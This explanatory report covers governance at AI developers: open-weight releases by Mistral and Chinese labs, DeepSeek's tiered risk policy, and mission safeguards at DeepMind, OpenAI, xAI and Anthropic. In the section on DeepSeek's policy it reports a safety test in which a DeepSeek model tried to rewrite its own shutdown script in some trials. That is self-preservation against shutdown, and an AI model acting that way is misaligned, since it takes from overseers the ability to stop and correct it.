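Mistral's founders came from DeepMind, where Arthur Mensch had worked, and Meta, where Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix had worked on the first Llama. They founded the company in Paris in April 2023, intending to give Europe a developer of its own and to publish models more freely than their American competitors did. Their first model came out that September under a licence that let anyone use it for any purpose.

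Mistral found it harder to stay independent. In February 2024 it kept its best model closed and agreed to sell it through Microsoft, which also took a small stake. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML became its largest shareholder in September 2025, giving Mistral a stronger European base. In December 2025 Mistral returned to openness at the top of its range by publishing the weights of its Large 3 model.

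Mistral's main selling point is that it makes European governments and companies less dependent on American suppliers. Open weights support this because customers can run the models on their own machines. Safety is a smaller part of Mistral's outlook. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) states that Mistral's leaders consistently play down frontier risk, though the institute campaigns on that risk and so expects developers to show a lot of concern.

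### Where the Chinese developers came from

DeepSeek came out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund in Hangzhou that used machine learning to trade shares. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their export in 2022. He set up DeepSeek in 2023 with the fund's money, so it did not need to please outside investors or sell a product quickly. In an explanation of how its models work, DeepSeek calls itself "a research team dedicated to exploring AGI" and says it follows an open-source approach. Liang told the Chinese publication 暗涌 (Waves) in 2024 that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage in a fast-changing technology, and that openness earns a company respect and helps it attract talent.

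Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, began in 2019 as a spin-off from a computer science laboratory at Tsinghua University in Beijing. State-backed funds are among its investors. The United States placed Zhipu on a trade blacklist in January 2025, and the company listed its shares in Hong Kong a year later. Yang Zhilin, a Tsinghua graduate who did research at Google and Meta during his doctorate in the United States, founded Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi, in 2023. Alibaba became a major investor in Moonshot.

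Alibaba, an online retailer with a large cloud business, developed its Qwen models in its cloud division. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, they had been in development long before DeepSeek became famous in January 2025. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, Luong (2026) counts more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

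### Why Chinese developers publish weights

DeepSeek's official reasons are about public benefit. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's new risk policy, lists them as faster research, economic innovation, outside scrutiny of models, local control of data, and less dependence on any single system.

There are also commercial reasons, including the shortage of chips. Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution researcher whom Krywko interviewed, points out that a developer without enough computers can spread its model further by letting other companies run it on theirs. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions days after launching Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand exceeded its capacity. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), specialists at a Shanghai conference described Huawei's AI chips as about two generations behind the best foreign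 ones. Chinese developers still did most of their frontier training on foreign chips, which they used through partners abroad.

But scarcity cannot be the whole explanation, as Chan himself says. Meta published Llama's weights without any comparable shortage. Competition also played a part. Stanford HAI notes that Baidu, a Chinese search company, used to keep its models closed but has since published the weights of some of its best ones. Once good models are free to download, a closed model of similar quality is hard to sell. Luong describes a feedback loop in which cheap, open models attract users, whose work improves the models and brings in more users.

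Moonshot's licences show how a company can publish its weights and still protect its income. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) compares two of them. The 2025 licence for Kimi K2 asked very large commercial users only to display the model's name. The K3 licence requires companies that sell access to AI models to make a separate agreement with Moonshot if they and their affiliates have revenue above $20 million over twelve months. Seven providers were already offering K3 on the day the weights came out, mostly at Moonshot's own price, so Moonshot could earn money from a model running on other companies' computers.

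### What Kimi K3 changed

Moonshot launched K3 on July 16, 2026, and published its 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, on July 27. It was the largest open-weight model yet. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* says that K3 trailed the two strongest closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but consistently outperformed the other models in the company's tests. Outside rankings supported much of this. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) places K3 third on the Vals Index, behind two Claude models.

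Only three months earlier, the gap had looked comfortable to American officials. In April, CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, had evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the frontier. The two assessments used different tests, so comparing them does not show exactly how much the gap had closed, but it does explain why K3 was a surprise. Before K3, American developers could argue about open weights on the assumption that any downloadable model would be well behind their own best models.

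K3 made that assumption doubtful, and the argument in Washington became more urgent. On the day Moonshot published the weights, Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and for tighter controls on the chips and distillation techniques that help China build such models. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Axios reported that he stopped short of supporting a general ban on open weights. Huang's letter in favour of openness had appeared three days earlier. Dean Ball, who in 2025 thought the benefits of open weights probably outweighed the risks, had joined OpenAI by the time K3 came out. Krywko quotes his warning that a world dominated by such models could lead to "full AI communism". OpenAI sells access to closed models, although it also backed Huang's letter.

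K3 also helped the Chinese government. Chatham House argues that Beijing's bid to lead international AI governance would lack force without impressive models, and K3 appeared just before China launched its World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) promoted K3 as open source. Moonshot instead says "open weight", as Willison observes. That term is narrower because the weights alone do not reveal a model's training data or history.

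### How state rules shape Chinese developers

China's leaders want both openness and control. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for open source and sharing in AI, but also for security, controllability and stronger awareness of risk. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) connects this with China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which give development and security equal emphasis. Those rules also require many public AI services to pass a security assessment and keep their output within the state's political limits. Chinese developers therefore worked under binding rules on content before most of them had published anything about catastrophic risks.

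The government has also considered restricting exports. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported talks with Alibaba, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) and Z.ai about new limits. The leaders of Chinese laboratories later told Asia Society researchers that they had felt no government pressure to close their models, but company leaders have good reason to be discreet about such talks.

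In October, Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models. Days later, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that, according to this account, the controls would apply when the technology itself goes abroad, but not when foreigners use a Chinese model through a website or app. Publishing a model's weights sends the technology abroad, so the freedom to publish may come to depend on official permission.

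### What they have promised on safety

Chinese developers signed collective pledges before they wrote detailed policies of their own. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Zhipu joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, whose signatories agreed to publish thresholds for dangerous capabilities. That December, 17 Chinese companies signed the safety commitments of a government-backed industry alliance. These commitments cover safety testing and dedicated safety teams, but companies face no legal penalty for breaking them.

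| Developer | Collective pledges | Its own safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Chinese industry commitments, 2024 | Policy summary, December 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Seoul commitments and Chinese industry commitments, 2024 | None by early June 2026 |
| Alibaba | Chinese industry commitments, 2024 | None by early June 2026 |
| Moonshot | Little public evidence | Little public evidence |

The entries for Zhipu and Alibaba rely on the Future of Life Institute, which stopped collecting evidence on June 3. DeepSeek had no framework at that point either, but on December 3 it published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

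DeepSeek compares each new model with its competitors, separately for each of these dangers. A model at level L1 poses less risk than the strongest open-weight model, and DeepSeek can publish it after ordinary safety checks. An L2 model matches or exceeds the strongest open-weight model but remains below the leading closed models. DeepSeek must then apply safeguards, consider releasing the model in stages and get its ethics committee's approval. An L3 model reaches the level of the leading closed models. DeepSeek can publish its weights only if an analysis shows a safety margin between the remaining risk and the company's red lines.

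At DeepSeek, approval to offer a model online does not count as approval to publish its weights. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains that this is because a downloaded model does not include the filters on DeepSeek's servers. For models it plans to publish, DeepSeek will therefore test each one without the filters before publishing it. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports a recent test by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation that DeepSeek had commissioned, in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of trials without the filters and 12% with them.

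The policy is more specific than anything DeepSeek had published before, but it leaves the company wide discretion. It sets no numerical limits, and DeepSeek does not promise to publish its analysis of the safety margin for an L3 model. The ethics committee has at least seven members from the company's management and teams, and it invites outside experts only when necessary. China's 2023 rules on ethics reviews also require such committees to have at least seven members, so regulation may have influenced the committee's design.

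Because DeepSeek compares its models with competitors' models, the upper limit of L1 rises when another developer publishes a stronger one, as Moonshot did with K3. DeepSeek can then publish a more dangerous model under its ordinary procedure than it could before. This is somewhat reasonable, since one more model adds little risk if an equally capable one is already free to download. But if several developers reasoned this way, each release would make the next one easier to justify.

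## What happened when safeguards on a developer's mission were tested?

DeepSeek's risk policy is too new for anyone to tell whether its ethics committee would block a release the company wanted. DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, which have longer records, each adopted a legal arrangement meant to hold the company to its mission under financial pressure or in a crisis. Google refused to extend DeepMind's arrangement, OpenAI kept part of its own under pressure from two state governments, and xAI gave up its status as a benefit corporation without announcing it.

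### DeepMind's ethics board

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders' main protection was a contract. *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's 2019 article for the Economist's magazine *1843*, calls it the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement and reports that senior London barristers drew it up. The agreement gave control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, if the company ever created any, to an Ethics Board that reportedly included all three founders. Google could use DeepMind's other work but could not take control of that technology by itself. This account comes from anonymous sources, and DeepMind declined to answer detailed questions about the agreement.

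The contract covered a technology that did not exist yet, and Google was funding DeepMind in the meantime. DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, and the £54 million it billed that year came from other companies owned by Alphabet, Google's parent.

An early test came in health care, which was not the contract's main subject. In 2016 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, launched a division to build an app that would warn hospital doctors when a patient was getting worse. Because the app needed patient records, he appointed an independent review panel and promised that the data would never be linked to Google's accounts, products or services. In November 2018 Google took over the division, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. DeepMind said that no contract would move to Google without the hospital's consent and that the transfer did not let Google use the data elsewhere.

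One member of the review panel, Mike Bracken, had already resigned. People Hodson interviewed said he had asked for the powers of a non-executive director and thought the panel was mostly for show. Its head, Julian Huppert, replied that members were unusually free to speak in public. Both may be right, since a panel can be free to criticise a takeover without having the power to stop it.

The founders meanwhile wanted more independence for the whole company. They suggested a legal structure like a nonprofit's, arguing that no single corporation should control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks in April 2021. Its reason was that it had already put too much money into DeepMind for independence to make sense, according to The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. DeepMind's losses had reached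 £477 million in 2019. Google also placed DeepMind's future work under a review council made up mostly of senior Google executives. DeepMind's spokesperson said that the company still had "operational autonomy" and Alphabet's full support.

The founders failed because they needed the agreement of a sole owner that had nothing to gain from giving it. They could threaten to leave, and Hodson thought the staff's loyalty to Demis Hassabis gave him real influence, but the founders had no legal right to a new structure. It is unclear what became of the original Ethics Board. It never faced the situation it was designed for, so it is not known whether Google would have obeyed it.

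Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026 and became chair. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the chief technology officer, took over day-to-day control and reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several engineers feared the barrier between DeepMind and Google was breaking down. Google disputes this and says DeepMind keeps its research autonomy. In Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Kavukcuoglu says the mission has not changed, but also that the company must work with "absolute intention and velocity". If Hodson was right about where Hassabis's influence came from, DeepMind now has less protection than it did in 2019.

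### OpenAI's capped-profit company

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so it had no owner to bargain with, but it needed to raise billions of dollars from investors without letting them take control. To do this, it announced a "capped-profit" company in March 2019 (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed limit, and the nonprofit would receive everything above it.

OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times the money they put in. As TechCrunch pointed out, someone who invested $10 million would reach the cap only after receiving $1 billion. Anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit, so if the stake paid out $1.5 billion, the nonprofit would get $500 million. The cap therefore would not affect payouts if OpenAI was an ordinary success, or even in most cases of extraordinary success. It was meant for the case in which AGI made OpenAI more valuable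 than any company before it.

OpenAI expected to set lower profit caps for later investors, and it negotiated each cap individually. *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a post on an online forum, says Altman described the cap in 2021 as "single digits now". The post also cites 2023 press reports that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times an investment would double in about four years. OpenAI had not publicly acknowledged the change.

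Besides the cap, OpenAI had rules about who controlled the company. The nonprofit's board governed the company, whose main legal duty was to the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

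The board also had the right to decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI, which mattered commercially because Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI. According to *Non-profit motives*, an article from November 2023, the board answered only to itself, and a majority of directors could add or remove board members.

### Altman's removal and return

By November 2023 the board had six members. Three were the founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Three other directors had left earlier that year, so four votes were now enough to dismiss Altman. The bylaws required neither a warning nor a formal meeting.

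Several people involved in Altman's dismissal explained their reasons under oath in 2026. Toner said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). McCauley had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", Piedmont Exedra reported. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported that Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, complained of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Sutskever had been weighing his concerns for about a year, Bloomberg reported. All four had helped to bring about the dismissal and had an interest in justifying it, but their accounts agree that the board could not supervise a chief executive if it could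 not rely on what he told it.

According to The Verge, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed the decision to remove Altman as chief executive on November 16. They announced it the next day, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Murati became interim chief executive. Brockman and several senior researchers resigned.

Investors began pressing for Altman's return almost at once. One of them, Thrive Capital, was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The dismissal put the sale at risk, so many employees stood to lose money if he stayed away. On November 19 the board chose another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch. Microsoft responded by announcing that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research team.

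On November 20, 745 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to resign unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed their letter and apologised for his part in the dismissal. Two days later Altman was chief executive again. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, but D'Angelo stayed. The economist Lawrence Summers and Bret Taylor, a former head of the software company Salesforce, joined him.

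Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at first, and Altman agreed to an investigation by an outside law firm. The firm concluded in March 2024 that his behaviour "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board. OpenAI did not publish a written report, so outsiders cannot judge how the lawyers reached their conclusion.

### Did the structure fail, or did the board misuse it?

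Altman has argued that the structure failed. In a podcast interview that came up at the trial, he said that the board could legally fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this "its own kind of governance failure", according to California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*. The directors had the votes to fire him but did not control the staff, the money or the computers, without which there would have been little left to govern. Employees had signed papers that put the Charter ahead of their shares, but no contract could force them to stay.

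The alternative view is that the board had enough power and used it badly. It accused Altman of dishonesty without giving examples, so employees and investors had no evidence to weigh against his account. McCauley testified that directors heard Altman and Brockman were calling staff to warn of an "evil coup". The directors gave Microsoft almost no notice, although OpenAI depended on its computers. They had also relied on a memo by Sutskever, who later admitted that he had not checked parts of it. Murati, their first interim chief executive, had supplied much of the evidence against Altman but soon tried to bring him back. The board would have had a better chance of making his removal last if it had documented its case and chosen a successor committed to the decision.

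The board clearly made serious mistakes, but they do not fully explain the result. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed the employees' letter because she feared OpenAI would fall apart without Altman and its staff would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. A better explanation from the board would not have removed that fear, or the prospect of losing the share sale. When dismissing a chief executive threatens to destroy the company, directors will find it hard to do, however well they prepare.

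The board kept its legal authority over OpenAI and used it to give in. Altman pointed out in court that the same board that had fired him also rehired him and appointed its own replacements.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

To raise more capital, OpenAI proposed in December 2024 to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that would control its own operations. The nonprofit would become a separate charity working on health care, education and science. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman later conceded that fundraising might be easier for a "fully normal company".

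The proposal threatened the nonprofit's control more directly than the crisis of 2023 had. Former employees and other charities asked the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, to block the plan. Both officials supervise charities in their states and can sue one that neglects its purpose. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from a coalition opposed to the plan, argued that OpenAI had a legally enforceable duty to put the public's interests ahead of investors'. A public benefit corporation only has to balance the two.

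On May 5, 2025, OpenAI said that the nonprofit would keep control after all. In a follow-up letter, the campaigners argued that the revised plan still did not adequately guarantee that the mission would legally come first, because "control" could mean little more than the right to choose directors, who would then have to weigh the mission against profit.

The two attorneys general settled the matter in October 2025, agreeing not to object in return for 20 concessions. The table is based on a comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

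| Safeguard | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Settlement of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit control | Yes, over management | No | Over safety and security decisions and the choice of directors |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2% of the shares, and all profits above the caps | Roughly 9–19% of the company's value, according to press reports | 26% of the shares, and a right to more if their price rises tenfold |
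| Promise to stop competing with a safer project that is close to AGI, and help it | Yes | Not by default | Yes, but not in the certificate of incorporation |

OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* presents the result as the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. The campaigners behind Not For Private Gain considered it contrary to the charitable mission but a "substantial improvement" on the first plan. They regretted that commercial interests could still outweigh the mission in some areas, such as lobbying. Their partial approval is more informative than OpenAI's self-praise because they had spent months opposing the conversion.

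The financial exchange is harder to judge. The nonprofit gave up its claim to profits above the caps for a 26% stake worth about $130 billion, which implies a value of $500 billion for the whole company. It gains if OpenAI becomes very valuable in the way other large companies have, but it may lose if AGI brings the enormous returns that the caps were meant to capture. Its right to extra shares makes up for some of that loss. But OpenAI has disclosed neither the number of those shares nor the terms of the old caps, so outsiders cannot work out whether the price was fair. Zvi Mowshowitz has argued that a fair price would have been more than half of the company, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

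Not For Private Gain also described a new conflict of interest. The nonprofit, which can halt a dangerous release, gets the extra shares only if the share price rises tenfold within 15 years, so it now has a financial reason to favour speed.

Although the first plan failed, investors got much of what they wanted. The caps disappeared, and the nonprofit lost its special claim to AGI. The attorneys general were able to save the parts that concerned safety because OpenAI had begun as a charity. If it had started as a public benefit corporation, only its shareholders could have sued to defend the mission.

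### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk's lawsuit was another attempt to enforce OpenAI's original purpose. He sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust by taking donations, including his, for a nonprofit and then using it to build a business that enriched insiders. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury rejected the case on May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation.

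The nine jurors decided only that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue, and they found that he had known about OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). Field's *Elon Musk loses his case against Sam Altman* reports that two of Musk's claims were filed too late and that a third also failed. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the case. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal (DW, 2026).

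The verdict therefore did not settle whether OpenAI betrayed its mission, though the jury heard evidence on that question. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that the nonprofit gave up significant value in Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 and in the 2025 restructuring, without properly assessing what it received in return. A lawyer for Microsoft, which was also a defendant, replied that the nonprofit's stake was now worth an estimated $200 billion. When the lawyer asked what part of its mission the nonprofit could not afford, Schizer answered that it could have had more.

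Piedmont Exedra reports that Musk's side had paid Schizer at least $300,000, and that many of his answers assumed facts that Musk's lawyers still had to prove. For example, he said no board should tolerate a chief executive who released a model without a safety review and lied about whether it needed one, even if the model turned out to be safe. He was not saying that Altman had done this.

The case also shows that a time limit on lawsuits works poorly when the change is gradual. OpenAI created its for-profit company in 2019, took much larger investments in later years and removed the caps in 2025. A donor may have little harm to show at the first step, and may have run out of time to sue once the harm is obvious. Musk's suit was a poor test of this problem because he had himself favoured a for-profit in 2017 and owned a competitor by 2024.

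### xAI's benefit status

Musk had also given that competitor, xAI, a public purpose. He set it up in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, a legal form that lets a for-profit company commit itself to a general benefit for society and the environment. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* reports that xAI had to have an outsider assess its compliance every year and publish a report.

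CNBC reported in August 2025, citing Nevada state records, that xAI had ended its status as a public benefit corporation by May 9, 2024. The company had not announced the change, and few people seem to have noticed. Fortune still listed xAI as a public benefit corporation in May 2025, and the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 comparison recorded its benefit filing. Musk was suing OpenAI over its drift from its founding purpose around the time his own company dropped its commitment.

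There is no public evidence that a particular crisis or investor caused xAI to end its status as a benefit corporation. The company could do so because shareholders can vote to end that status, and Musk controlled the company.

### Who could enforce the safeguards

The safeguards depended on who could defend them. The attorneys general could take OpenAI to court and did not need its money or staff. OpenAI's directors had stronger formal powers, but they needed the cooperation of the people they were trying to overrule. DeepMind's founders needed Google's money and consent, and at xAI nobody independent of Musk had a right to object.

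Publicity also helped, because OpenAI announced its plan in December 2024 and opponents had months to organise before it took effect. Google and DeepMind kept their agreement private, and xAI did not announce its change of status, so the public had no chance to object to either.

DeepMind and OpenAI also set their most ambitious protections to apply only once AGI existed. DeepMind's Ethics Board was to control AGI, and OpenAI reserved it for the nonprofit. But investors and owners renegotiated without waiting for AGI. Google had rejected DeepMind's independence by 2021, and OpenAI gave up the nonprofit's claim to AGI in 2025.

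## Who can overrule the management of each developer today?

A company's directors can normally overrule its chief executive and dismiss one who refuses to obey. The risk they take in doing so depends on who can appoint and remove them. Suppose most of a developer's directors want to stop the release of a new model because they think it is dangerous, but the chief executive insists on going ahead. At each of the main American developers, the directors would have the legal power to stop the release, but at some they might soon be removed.

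| Developer | Who elects the directors | Who could replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A trust elects four, and a shareholder vote controlled by the founders elects three | The trust and the founders, each for their own seats |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | The foundation, though many of its directors sit on both boards |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders | Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they vote together |
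| Meta | Meta's shareholders | Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive |
| xAI | SpaceX's shareholders | Elon Musk, the chief executive |
| Microsoft | Microsoft's shareholders | A majority of shareholders, none of whom has control |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI have a separate body whose job is to protect a mission. The two bodies work quite differently.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. Most matters that come before its shareholders go to a general vote, which also elects three of the seven directors. The founders have a majority of that vote, no matter how little of the company they own.

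| Class | Main holders | Voting rights | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One vote per share, and 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
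| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

The founders would win even if every public shareholder voted against them. Lichtenberg quotes the prospectus's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. When Anthropic filed in October, each founder owned about 240 million Class A shares, which by Lichtenberg's figures gave the seven of them roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes, but they would still have control, because the Class F share keeps its 50.1% no matter how many shares they give away or how many new ones Anthropic issues.

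No founder can use the Class F share alone. Its owners are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. While all seven remain, Dario Amodei needs the support of at least three of the others. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes follow those of the Class A holders, so the other shareholders would decide.

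The Class F share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, as Reuters reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* The trust would still elect its four directors. Companies once used staggered terms to slow hostile takeovers, because a buyer could not replace the whole board in one election. Most large American companies have given them up, since they also make directors less responsive to shareholders.

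Class N shares keep Anthropic's largest partners out of general votes. Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4% after the IPO, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Seven companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, also bought $26 billion of Class N shares in a private sale alongside the public one. A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it to an unrelated buyer.

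These partners can influence Anthropic even without votes. Several of them supply it with chips or computing capacity, under contracts that set when it can draw on financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Zinner cautions that the existence of these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

### How the trust chooses directors

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, four of which were filled when the company filed its final prospectus. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who also advises the US government on national security. Stubbs, the newest trustee, was appointed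 days before Anthropic filed to go public, a step that would put more pressure on its unusual structure, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

Trustees appoint new trustees by majority vote and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. Before making an appointment, they must notify the board's nominating and governance committee. Daniela Amodei, one of the founders, sits on that committee, so she hears about a new trustee in advance, but the notice doesn't give her the power to block the appointment. Nasdaq normally expects such a committee to be independent of management, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company".

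The trust fills four of the board's seven seats, which gives it a majority. But Zinner reports that filling one of those four requires additional approval, so the trust can fill only three on its own.

An empty board seat could matter even more. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the board as of early October. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The trust's fourth seat had been vacant since May. The other three directors were Dario and Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected.

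Suppose Dario Amodei insisted on a release and all of the trust's directors opposed it. With a full board, they would win by four votes to three. With the trust's fourth seat empty, the vote would be tied at three to three, and under the charter in force in October, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust could therefore have lost because it was slow to fill a seat. The charter that took effect when the company went public may have changed this rule.

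The trust has little power to stop a release itself, and its trustees act mainly through the directors they choose. Popular AI points out that, according to the prospectus, the trustees have no role in daily management or in setting strategy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss magazine's version of a Wall Street Journal article, is therefore too broad in describing the trust as able to stop company decisions.

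Anthropic's safety policy normally leaves the final judgement on a model's risks to the chief executive and another executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer. But according to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway. Sharma, who advises international bodies on AI standards, asks who would ensure that management obtained those approvals first.

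Anthropic must also warn the trust before certain major steps. Under the pre-flotation charter, these included the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else and the sale of a majority of the company's shares. The LessWrong post suggests that the warning is meant to give the trust time to object through its directors. The post's examples do not include ordinary product releases.

### How the trust can be overridden

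Accounts of who can override the trust differ, partly because they describe different documents from different years. The lawyers who helped design the trust wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a supermajority of stockholders, well over half, could change the trust and its powers. They called this a failsafe that protected stockholders from the trustees. The required majority would rise over time, as Anthropic gained experience and its technology became more powerful.

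However, the charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026 contained no such override. Under it, the Class T stock could become ordinary stock only if both the trust and a supermajority of several classes of shareholders consented. The two accounts are compatible because the charter protected that stock, while a separate trust agreement, still secret at the time, contained the power to change or dissolve the trust.

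In June, Fortune (2026) still described the power to overrule the trust as a "kill switch" held by a supermajority of investors. The flotation seems to have changed who holds it. After reading the October prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. This gives the employees' Class E shares a role in the override. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) limits those shares' vote to certain matters, and Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported in September that they would act as tie-breakers on some corporate issues.

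If Mowshowitz is right, outside investors can no longer remove the trust against the founders' wishes, but the founders can remove it without the trustees' agreement if enough employees support them. He does not say in his summary how large a majority of employees they would need, or whether other shareholders would also vote.

Anthropic's employees may not be much of an obstacle if the founders want to overrule the trust. OpenAI's staff sided with Sam Altman against the board in 2023, when many of them had money at stake. Anthropic employees who own its ordinary shares could also lose money if a release were delayed. But many of them joined because of the company's reputation for caution, and they might refuse to help the founders overrule the trust if it had warned of a serious danger. The employees' vote therefore makes an override harder only when they disagree with the founders.

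Outsiders would also find it hard to make the trust do its job. Sharma explains that shareholders can enforce the trust agreement in court only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep them throughout the case. At the flotation price of $83 a share, a holding of that size would cost tens of billions of dollars. Amazon and Google each own more than 10% of the company, but their Class N shares have no general votes and so presumably do not count. The trustees, Anthropic and the founders' company can each enforce the agreement too, so most of the power to sue lies with people who already have a role in running Anthropic.

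Shareholders have another legal remedy that is easier to use. Delaware lets the holders of $2 million of shares in a listed public benefit corporation sue if they think its directors failed to balance profit against the company's other purposes. But the law gives directors a lot of room to decide how to strike that balance.

### Is the trust strong enough, and does it know enough about AI?

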